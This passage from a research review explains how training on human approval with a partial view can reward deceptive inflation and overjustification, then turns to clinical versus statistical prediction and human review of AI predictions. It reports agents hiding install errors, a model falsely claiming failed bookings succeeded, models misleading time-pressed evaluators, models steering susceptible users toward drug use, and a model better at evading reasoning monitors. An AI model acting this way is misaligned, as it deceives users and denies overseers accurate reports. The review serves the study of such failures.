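$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

where $o$ is the log that $s$ produces and the sum covers everything the rater thinks might have happened. $G_{\text{obs}}$ measures how good the run looks. Training then searches for the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. Call this average $J_{\text{obs}}$, and call the average of the true return $J$. The developers wanted the highest $J$.

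The two averages would be equal if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced the logs and reasoned about it perfectly. The rater would then know how often a clean log hides a failure and would mark clean logs down by the right amount. No real rater knows the policy or reasons about it this well, especially during training, when the policy keeps changing.

Any single run can look better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error $E^+$ and an underestimation error $E^-$:

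$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big) \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

They then compare a policy with a reference policy. The policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but it is actually worse.

"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the rater's beliefs, whatever the agent intends. Overjustification is less intuitive because the agent gives the rater more accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student needs only fifteen minutes to report on last week's work and can use the rest for planning. If the student reports for the whole hour, the adviser is better informed, but the project suffers because there is no time left to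 plan.

Their main theorem compares the truly best policy with the one that looks best. If neither is also best by the other standard, and each run always produces the same observation, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple. Averaged over runs,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best to the rater raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right-hand side must increase. This means that either $\bar{E}^+$ rises or $\bar{E}^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar{E}^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar{E}^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

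The theorem does not quantify the loss, and it concerns a fully optimized policy. It also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The proof allows the rater's beliefs, $B$, to be any set of beliefs, reasonable or not, so the theorem also covers a rater who had the whole run on screen but misread it. The model has the same incentive whether the rater overlooked an error message or could not see it.

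### When hiding an error pays

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater reads the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation still appears in the log, but after a failed one, the log looks as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. The rater dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure loses an extra $r$ points.

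Let $p_H$ be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give, on seeing nothing about CUDA, that the agent tried, failed and hid it. Hiding only makes a difference when the installation fails. A failure in the log then costs 5 points in the rater's eyes, while a silent log costs $p_H(5+r)$ on average. Hiding therefore looks better when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards concealment, because the silent log loses 4.8 points and an honest error message loses 5. If the rater minded concealment far more, with $r = 20$, any suspicion above 20% would deter it.

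The table shows the true and apparent values of three policies when $r = 1$, first with a 50% chance of success and a suspicion of 50%, then with a 10% chance of success and a suspicion of 90%.

| Policy | True value, even odds | Apparent value, even odds | True value, 10% chance | Apparent value, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
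| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At even odds, the best policy is to try installing CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them, a behavior called deceptive inflation. More suspicion from the rater would solve the problem here, because the agent does better by logging its errors once that suspicion is above 83%.

A more suspicious rater doesn't help when the CUDA installation is unlikely to succeed. The installation is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above one in three, so at 10% the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves no CUDA output in the log, and a suspicious rater takes that for concealment. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts the installation openly, even though it will probably fail, just to show that nothing is hidden. This is called overjustification. With a less suspicious rater,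 the agent would make the same bad attempt and hide the errors. No level of suspicion makes it stop, because an attempt with hidden errors always looks better to the rater than stopping does. If the attempt fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, the rater sees the success.

Verbose logging becomes attractive when a log without errors could mean success. In another example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. Success is worth 5 points and failure costs 1. If the agent switches on verbose logging, the log shows that a successful installation worked, but the added clutter then costs $r$ points. With even odds of success and $r = 1$, an attempt with default logging is worth 2 points on average, an attempt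 with verbose logging 1.5 and stopping 0, all measured relative to the value of having Python.

Let $p_D$ be the rater's trust that a silent log means NumPy is installed. Stopping then looks worth $5p_D$ points, which beats the verbose attempt when $p_D$ is above 0.3. If the rater is more trusting than this, the agent stops after Python and gets credit for NumPy as well. If the rater is less trusting, it produces logs that nobody wants. It never settles on the quiet attempt, which is the best policy, because that can only produce a visible failure or the same silent log as stopping. For a chance of success $p$, the agent switches between stopping and verbose logging at

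$$p_D = \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices. In the CUDA example, the agent's behavior switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the formula's prediction in all but four of the combinations they tried.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

Developers often know what a rater could see. If they also knew how the rater interpreted it, they could treat each judgment as feedback on what the rater believed had happened, rather than on what actually happened. This approach sometimes works.

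The difficulty is that the rater's choices reveal only the expected return of each log. Lang and colleagues write this as $\mathbf{B}G$, a table of beliefs multiplied by the returns. Another set of returns $\tilde{G}$ would lead to exactly the same choices if

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every run's return doesn't change which run is best. The kernel of $\mathbf{B}$, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whichever log they see. $\Gamma$ adds up the rewards over a run, and its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains every change that could come from giving each state of the computer its own reward. A change in both sets doesn't affect the rater's choices, so developers can't detect it by collecting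 more of them.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, developers could add 100 points to the return for success with errors discarded and subtract 100 from the return for success with errors logged, and the new returns would still fit every choice the rater made. An agent trained on these returns would always discard its error messages.

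The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The rater is unsure only about the silent log, which could result from either a quiet success or no attempt. Developers can work out the value of making no attempt from other logs that leave no doubt about what happened. They can then use that value and the rater's judgment of the silent log to work out the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tried the corrected method in four settings that standard RLHF got wrong, two from each example. It found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the CUDA example at even odds, the agent kept hiding errors. The method succeeded in the other CUDA setting, but the ambiguity remained there, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck. The theory therefore explains only the two successes in the NumPy example. In all four settings, they gave the method the simulated rater's exact beliefs.

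When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes about the returns. With ambiguity, the correction can lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does. Lang and colleagues constructed a case where this happens even though the returns fit the choices perfectly.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody who reads a thousand-line log assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Write $\lambda(s)$ for the list of features that a run really has, $\epsilon(o)$ for the list the rater believes it has, and $R$ for how much the rater values each one. Then

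$$G(s) = \lambda(s) \cdot R \qquad\qquad \text{rater's score} = \epsilon(o) \cdot R$$

Developers use the scores and the beliefs to solve for $R$, and then apply $R$ to the true features.

Suppose a rater gives 2 points to a program they believe works and has no security hole, and −3 to one they believe works but has a hole. Working is then worth 2 points, and a hole takes away 5. If the first program has a hole that the rater missed, its true value is −3. The rater's mistake does no harm as long as developers know about it.

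The method fails if the rater never notices a hole in any program. The scores then contain no information about how bad holes are, so returns that reward holes fit the feedback as well as returns that punish them. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the returns if every run's true features are a weighted sum of the features the rater believes various observations have. In practice, raters have to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes, though they can miss it often.

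Developers don't have a list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a capable AI model as a substitute. Activity recorded while the model processes the full run stands in for $\lambda$. A second set of activity, meant to reflect only what the rater understood, stands in for $\epsilon$. Developers fit a linear formula that predicts the rater's scores from the second set, then apply it to the first. Some linear formula has to translate the model's internal features into the rater's, for true features and mistaken beliefs alike, but the features needn't match one for one.

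If the rater's only handicap is that part of the record is hidden, correcting for it requires only a small change to RLHF. Developers train the reward model on what the rater saw, then have it score the whole run. Standard RLHF trains the reward model on the whole run, so it learns to give runs with hidden failures the scores that raters gave to logs that looked clean.

If the rater had the whole record but lacked the skill to understand it, the substitute for $\epsilon$ has to miss whatever the rater missed. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, with good reason, because a model can imitate a person's answers without its internal activity changing to match the person's beliefs. The proposal also assumes that the value of a run is linear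 in its features and that the model's internal activity captures everything the rater cares about. Lang and Forré leave all of these assumptions for others to test.

### Failures that the rater could not see

Evidence from trained models goes back to 2017, when Amodei, Christiano and Ray described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watched videos of its attempts and gave feedback. Lang and Forré recount that these raters sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. The raters could see the hand, but depth is hard to judge in a flat video. A second camera would probably have helped them more than watching the video again.

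The experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) match the theory more closely. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees the conversation but not the model's use of the tool.

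Users tended to react badly when told of an error, and the model learned not to mention it. Sometimes it told them the booking had gone through, acted as though it had not yet tried to book, or discouraged the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Falsely claiming success is a nearly pure case of deceptive inflation, because the user rates a failed booking as a successful one.

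Williams and colleagues then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This could stop the lying, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The experiment shows that ordinary training will teach a model to exploit customers who punish an honest error message. It can't show how often real customers would punish one, because a language model simulated all the users.

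Commercial models have a milder form of the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI was already testing for similar behavior. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception in coding tasks and with a broken search tool.

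Someone who reads only the agent's final report can't tell that a file was missing if the report doesn't mention it, so the omission makes the work look more complete. The theory predicts this behavior, but the tests measure finished models, so they don't show that raters' partial view caused it. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, which suggests that the models can recognize the obstacles but don't always report them. Omission rates may also be lower in real use, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison.

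A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning has a fuller view than the user does. But GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading such monitors, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Evaluators who had everything but time

People can also reward bad work when they can see all of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

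The team compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of answers and arguments like those in the task. The team rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

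| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With two possible answers, random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and the evaluators did worse than that after the model had one kind of training. They were not much better than chance even before the model was trained, which shows how hard the task was in three minutes.

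The raters also put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

The models had become harder to check. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one choice and end up defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of following the logic. In one case, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the model wrote before training was also wrong and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find in the code.

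Nothing was hidden from these evaluators. The reference answers for the reading task came from people who had read the same passages with no time limit, so more time or skill would have prevented many of the errors. Showing the evaluators more material would not have helped, because they already had more than they could read in the time allowed. These results are therefore evidence about haste and limited skill, although people often cite them alongside work on partial views.

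The programming reward is an exception. Wen and colleagues chose the two simplest tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward during training depended only on those two test results, so a program that passed both earned full marks whatever its other faults. The trained model then misled evaluators even though they could read the full code.

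The team also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. The misleading answers therefore probably came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now small and old, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. But training on approval can clearly make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

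### Users who reward bad advice

Some raters see the whole reply, have time to read it and reward it because it is harmful. In another task, Williams and colleagues simulated people who told a therapy chatbot about an urge, for example to take drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority gave them when the chatbot encouraged the urge. Short descriptions of the users, which presented them as independent or easily led, gave clues to which group each user was in.

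Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to use drugs, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say outright that those users were gullible but differed in other ways. The description is a cue about how the rater will judge the response, not about whether using drugs is a good idea. A fuller view or more time would not have changed these users' ratings.

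Random checks can easily miss harm that affects so few users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. Making up to three quarters of the training data ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

The model's written reasoning was a weak safeguard. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

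Paid raters are harder to target in this way, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. They lose that protection when they hold the conversations themselves, because their messages give the model clues about them.

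## Why statistical rules predict better than clinicians

The usual worry in AI oversight is that the rater sees less than the model. Psychologists have spent almost a century comparing the predictions of simple formulas with those of experts who know at least as much about the case. The formulas usually do as well or better. Whether this is a reason to trust models over the people who check them depends on where the formulas' advantage comes from.

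In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts of a case by judgment. "Clinicians" here include parole boards, admissions committees and recruiters as well as doctors and psychologists. Statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, combines the facts by a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum or a table of past frequencies. Either method can use facts of any kind, so a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

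### Seventy years of comparisons

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison between clinicians and statistical rules back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 paroled prisoners in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted the ones that experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting successful paroles and much worse at predicting failures, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

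In 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of first-year grades with those of a formula. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counselors had both of those, plus several other test results, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did and men's grades less well.

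A 1941 study by Wittman is odder because the clinicians themselves supplied the formula's data. Psychiatric staff rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 points, some as subjective as whether the patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. A scale then predicted how well electroshock therapy would work by adding up the ratings, using weights chosen by judgment from earlier research. The scale predicted the correct outcome, out of five, for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the staff did so for about 45%. The staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their forecasts look more accurate than they were.

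The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He scored one in the clinicians' favor, but it turned out to contain a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies in 1989 and found much the same result.

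William Grove then searched for every comparison on health or human behavior published in English since the 1920s. He found 136 usable studies, on outcomes as varied as cancer recovery, business failures and football games. He counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies and the clinicians in 8, and the other 64 were ties. In the full analysis, published in 2000, Grove and four colleagues put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

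The eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common. This disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find a kind of prediction that clinicians excel at. Experience and professional training also made little difference.

Narrower reviews had similar results. A 2006 review of predictions by mental health practitioners covered 67 studies and found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in the most rigorous comparisons. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students. The figures below are average correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

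| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula tends to predict more accurately on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage over the experts disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts didn't do better than the formula on either.

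### The clinicians usually had more information

Grove and Meehl accepted a study only if the clinicians and the formula had the same information, or if one had everything the other had and more. The clinicians had extra information in most of the studies, and the formula never did. Kuncel and colleagues did not allow formulas to use information the experts lacked, and in many of their cases the experts had more information than the formula.

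The formula's cues often come from the experts. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook, describes a typical design in which researchers ask doctors which features of an electrocardiogram they look at, then fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from those features.

Any bias in the information favored the clinicians, which makes their worse performance hard to excuse. The formula predicted better because it made better use of facts the clinicians already had, not because it picked up cues they missed. These studies therefore can't show how much a model gains from cues that people miss, or whether people can tell when a model that uses them has gone wrong.

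Extra information may even have hurt clinicians' predictions. In the 2000 analysis, clinicians did worse relative to statistical rules when the material included an interview. A person who has just met a candidate can easily give the meeting too much weight, which a formula avoids by giving the interview a fixed weight.

Nearly half of the studies Grove reviewed found no clear winner between the formula and the clinicians. Grove and Meehl argue for crediting these ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding what to buy, but it is not evidence that the formula is more accurate. The formula's advantage is also smaller in medical diagnosis than the totals suggest. A 2015 review found that diagnostic prediction rules, which estimate the chance of a disease from statistics on earlier patients, were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Doctors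 and rules seemed to differ mostly in how readily they cleared a patient of the disease, and whichever cleared more patients generally missed more cases.

Another complaint is that researchers favored the formula by giving clinicians a list of numbers instead of letting them see the patient. This complaint has some merit, and we can measure how much.

### The lens model equation

Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge infers a criterion from cues, became a tool for measurement in 1964, when psychologists worked out how to split a judge's accuracy into parts. The method fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One sum predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the judge will say. The correlation $r$ between the judgments and the outcomes is then

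$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

| Term | What it measures | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| $R_e$ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome | 0.7 |
| $R_s$ | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own answers | 0.8 |
| $G$ | The correlation between the predictions of the two sums | 0.9 |
| $C$ | The correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judgments that the sums fail to predict | 0 or 0.2 |

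Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' grades from their test scores and school records. $R_e$ is below 1 because grades also depend on factors like illness and luck, which nobody can predict from an application. $G$ is below 1 if the officer relies too much on test scores. $R_s$ is below 1 if the officer treats similar applicants differently from one day to the next.

$C$ captures anything useful in those departures from routine. Suppose the officer marks up some applicants because of remarks in their teachers' letters, which aren't among the cues. If those applicants get better grades than their scores and records predict, $C$ is positive. It is also positive if the officer correctly combines the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't express. The two square roots measure how much of the outcome and of the judgments the sums leave unexplained, and so limit how much $C$ can affect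 the officer's accuracy.

With the example values and $C = 0$, the officer's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8$, or about 0.50. With $C = 0.2$, it rises to 0.59.

Now replace the officer with the weighted sum that predicts the officer's answers. The sum never has an off day, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second half of the equation disappears. What remains is

$$r_{\text{model}} = G\,R_e = 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$$

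So a model of the officer predicts better than the officer, even when the officer has some insight. The officer would predict better only if $C$ exceeded about 0.29. A formula fitted to the grades themselves would score 0.70, because its weights would be correct as well as consistent.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered these quantities for 259 tasks from five decades of research, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, the judges' accuracy was 0.55, that of models of the judges was 0.64, and that of the best weighted sum of the cues was 0.79. Consistency alone would therefore have raised the judges' accuracy by about 0.09, and better weights would have added a further 0.15. These figures are rough because they average over very different tasks and most of the formulas were never tested on new cases. But they suggest that inconsistency explains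 only part of the formula's advantage, and that people also give the cues the wrong weights.

$C$ averaged only 0.05, so judges' departures from their own routine contained little insight. It was higher in the kinds of task that critics say the experiments neglect. $C$ was 0.13 when judges had to find or work out the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them, and 0.17 for experts, compared with 0.03 for novices. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who found their own cues reached an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for those given a list. Experiments that give experts a list of cues probably underrate them. Even so, in every category of task that Karelaia and Hogarth examined, the model of the judge did better on average than the judge.

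In the equation, facts that only the judge knows contribute to $C$. A cue that only the machine can use would raise the best achievable $R_e$ above anything the judge's cues allow, but these studies almost never gave the machine such a cue.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea of the consistent substitute on real diagnoses. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire called the MMPI. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked both the psychologists and their models against the diagnoses.

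Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. Even when Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were more accurate than their psychologists.

The lens model equation explains the size of the gain. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, and insight beyond the weighted sum raised it by a little under 0.05. The model has neither effect, so it is slightly more accurate. A model trained on a radiologist's labels, careless slips included, can likewise become more accurate than the radiologist because it removes random error.

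A weighted-sum model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, even when the correct rule isn't a weighted sum. Many psychologists believed that MMPI scores had to be read as a pattern, with the meaning of one score depending on the others, and a weighted sum can seem too crude to capture that kind of thinking. Goldberg cites an earlier experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson taught people to judge objects by size, shape and color, using a rule that deliberately wasn't a weighted sum. After long practice, one person's judgments correlated 0.84 with the right answers, while a weighted-sum model of the same person reached 0.89.

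Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition or a model of a judge. Improper models do surprisingly well. In Goldberg's data, for example, a formula that adds three of the MMPI scores and subtracts two, all with equal weight, correlated 0.44 with the diagnoses, while the best possible weights on all 11 scores reached only 0.46.

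Any weighted sum of the cues has an accuracy equal to $R_e$ multiplied by its correlation with the best weighted sum. Suppose there are two cues on the same scale, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and the best formula gives the first cue twice the weight of the second. Equal weights produce scores that correlate 0.98 with the best formula's. If the best formula's accuracy, $R_e$, is 0.70, the accuracy with equal weights is 0.69. But if someone wrongly believes that the second cue counts against the outcome and subtracts it instead of adding it, the correlation drops to 0.19 and the accuracy to 0.13.

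The exact weights in a statistical rule hardly matter, but choosing useful cues and getting their direction right matters a great deal. Grove and Meehl point out that, according to work by Dawes and Corrigan, randomly chosen weights do as well as weights that imitate a clinician. If so, a model of a clinician may succeed mainly because it adds up sensible cues the same way every time, with little contribution from the clinician's particular weights.

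### What recorded outcomes contribute

All these comparisons needed a record of what happened to the prisoners, students or patients. Some rules were built without that record. Burgess took the direction of each factor from expert opinion, and Goldberg's models used only the psychologists' ratings. But without outcomes, nobody could have known whether these rules predicted well, or corrected them if they didn't.

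Goldberg proposed modeling judges specifically for situations with no outcomes to learn from, such as a suicide prevention line that seldom finds out what happened to its callers. Goldberg also quoted a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings removed most of the noise, raising $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89, but it barely improved their weighting of the scores, raising $G$ only from 0.68 to 0.72. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses and a model of the average correlated 0.33, so modeling added nothing after averaging. The best weights would have reached 0.46. Most of the gap between 0.35 and 0.46 came from weights the psychologists shared, so consulting more of them or making them consistent would not have removed it.

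One psychologist's model did reach 0.43, but Goldberg could identify that psychologist only by looking at the diagnoses. The most consistent judges were no more accurate than the others, and agreement with the group didn't identify the best judge either. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group were about as accurate as the group, while models of those who disagreed were either much better or much worse. Li and Cai address the same problem in their proof that labels alone may not reveal which raters to learn from.

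Goldberg's result is less reassuring for reward models, which are also models of their judges. A weighted sum of 11 numbers leaves out most of a person's odd habits because it can't reproduce them, but a large network can learn them. Goldberg's models also only had to rank existing patients, whereas a reward model scores the outputs of a model that is being trained to score well.

Learning the outcomes of past cases can also improve predictions, and Grove and Meehl think it helps formulas more than people. In one of Goldberg's earlier studies, judges learned the right answer after each of 861 cases and still did much worse than a simple formula with equal weights. If a formula leaves out something useful, a statistician can add it and the formula will apply it every time, while a person who learns the same lesson may still forget it. Grove and Meehl estimate that a clinic could check a borrowed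 formula by having a clerk or trainee tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

In some of these studies, however, the outcome was someone's opinion rather than a more objective record, such as a parole violation or a bankruptcy. The diagnoses in Goldberg's data came from clinicians, and Kuncel and colleagues used supervisors' ratings as a main measure of job performance. Like the knee model, a formula fitted to such opinions can score well by repeating their mistakes.

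### The broken leg

Meehl raised the best-known objection to formulas in the 1954 book. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew this would ignore the formula.

Formulas leave such facts out because each is too rare to study. But there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they could affect a good number of cases. So in principle, a clinician who watches for them should be able to improve on the formula by occasionally overriding it.

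The new fact has to be strong evidence to reverse the prediction. An 84% chance that X will go to the movies means odds of 5.25 to 1. Staying home becomes the better bet only if the fact is more than 5.25 times as likely on a night when X stays home as on a night when X goes out. A hip cast is easily strong enough. But suppose X looked tired at lunch, and that this is twice as likely on nights at home. The tiredness is evidence that X will stay home, but it only lowers the odds of going to about 2.6 to 1, or a 72% chance, so predicting a night at home would usually be a mistake.

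Grove and Meehl observe that two things are nearly certain in the broken-leg case. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in one can't easily get to a cinema. Most of the special circumstances that clinicians cite are more like tiredness, which is harder to observe and has a less certain effect. A parole board that senses remorse in a prisoner, for example, may be wrong about the remorse and about how much remorse reduces crime.

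Arithmetic suggests that clinicians make such exceptions too often. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction for 100 cases and agree on 80. They are equally accurate on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. The clinician therefore beats the formula overall only if the clinician is right on more than half of the 20. Since clinicians rarely beat formulas overall, Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong.

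They go on to admit that this conclusion is too quick, because many disagreements aren't deliberate overrides. Suppose 15 of the 20 disagreements come from the clinician's inconsistency or poor weighting, and the clinician is right on 5 of them. The other 5 come from genuine special facts, and the clinician is right on 4. The clinician then gets 9 of the 20 right and the formula gets 11, but someone who followed the formula on the 15 and the clinician on the 5 would get 14. A hospital that forbade every override because of the overall figures would miss those three extra correct predictions. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested teaching clinicians to follow the formula by default and to set a high threshold for departing from it.

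Clinicians are unlikely to learn that threshold from experience. They remember the cases in which overriding the formula would have prevented a mistake but tend to forget those in which it would have caused one, and few keep a tally. Grove and Meehl think this habit of counting hits and ignoring misses also explains most superstitions.

When a model uses a cue that the human reviewer can't perceive, the roles in the example can be reversed, so that the decisive fact is available only to the model. A reviewer who knows only X's habits would find the prediction that X will stay home absurd and override it. The reviewer would do the same if the model had simply made a mistake, and couldn't tell from the screen which had happened.

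## Human review of predictions that rest on unseen cues

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Often this means someone reviews each prediction and can override it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the overseer's tasks, which include catching inaccurate outputs, noticing manipulation, judging whether a decision is fair, and stepping in. Catching inaccurate outputs is especially hard when predictions rest on cues the reviewer can't perceive, because a correct prediction can look exactly like a mistake.

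Suppose a model decides whether knees have arthritis and is right on 90 out of 100. A radiologist working alone is right on 80, and the two make mistakes independently. They disagree on 26 knees, of which the model is right on 18 and the radiologist on 8. If the radiologist always defers to the model, the review changes nothing and 90 answers are correct. If the radiologist overrides every prediction that looks wrong, the final answers are the radiologist's own and 80 are correct, because the overrides fix 8 errors but replace 18 correct predictions with wrong ones.

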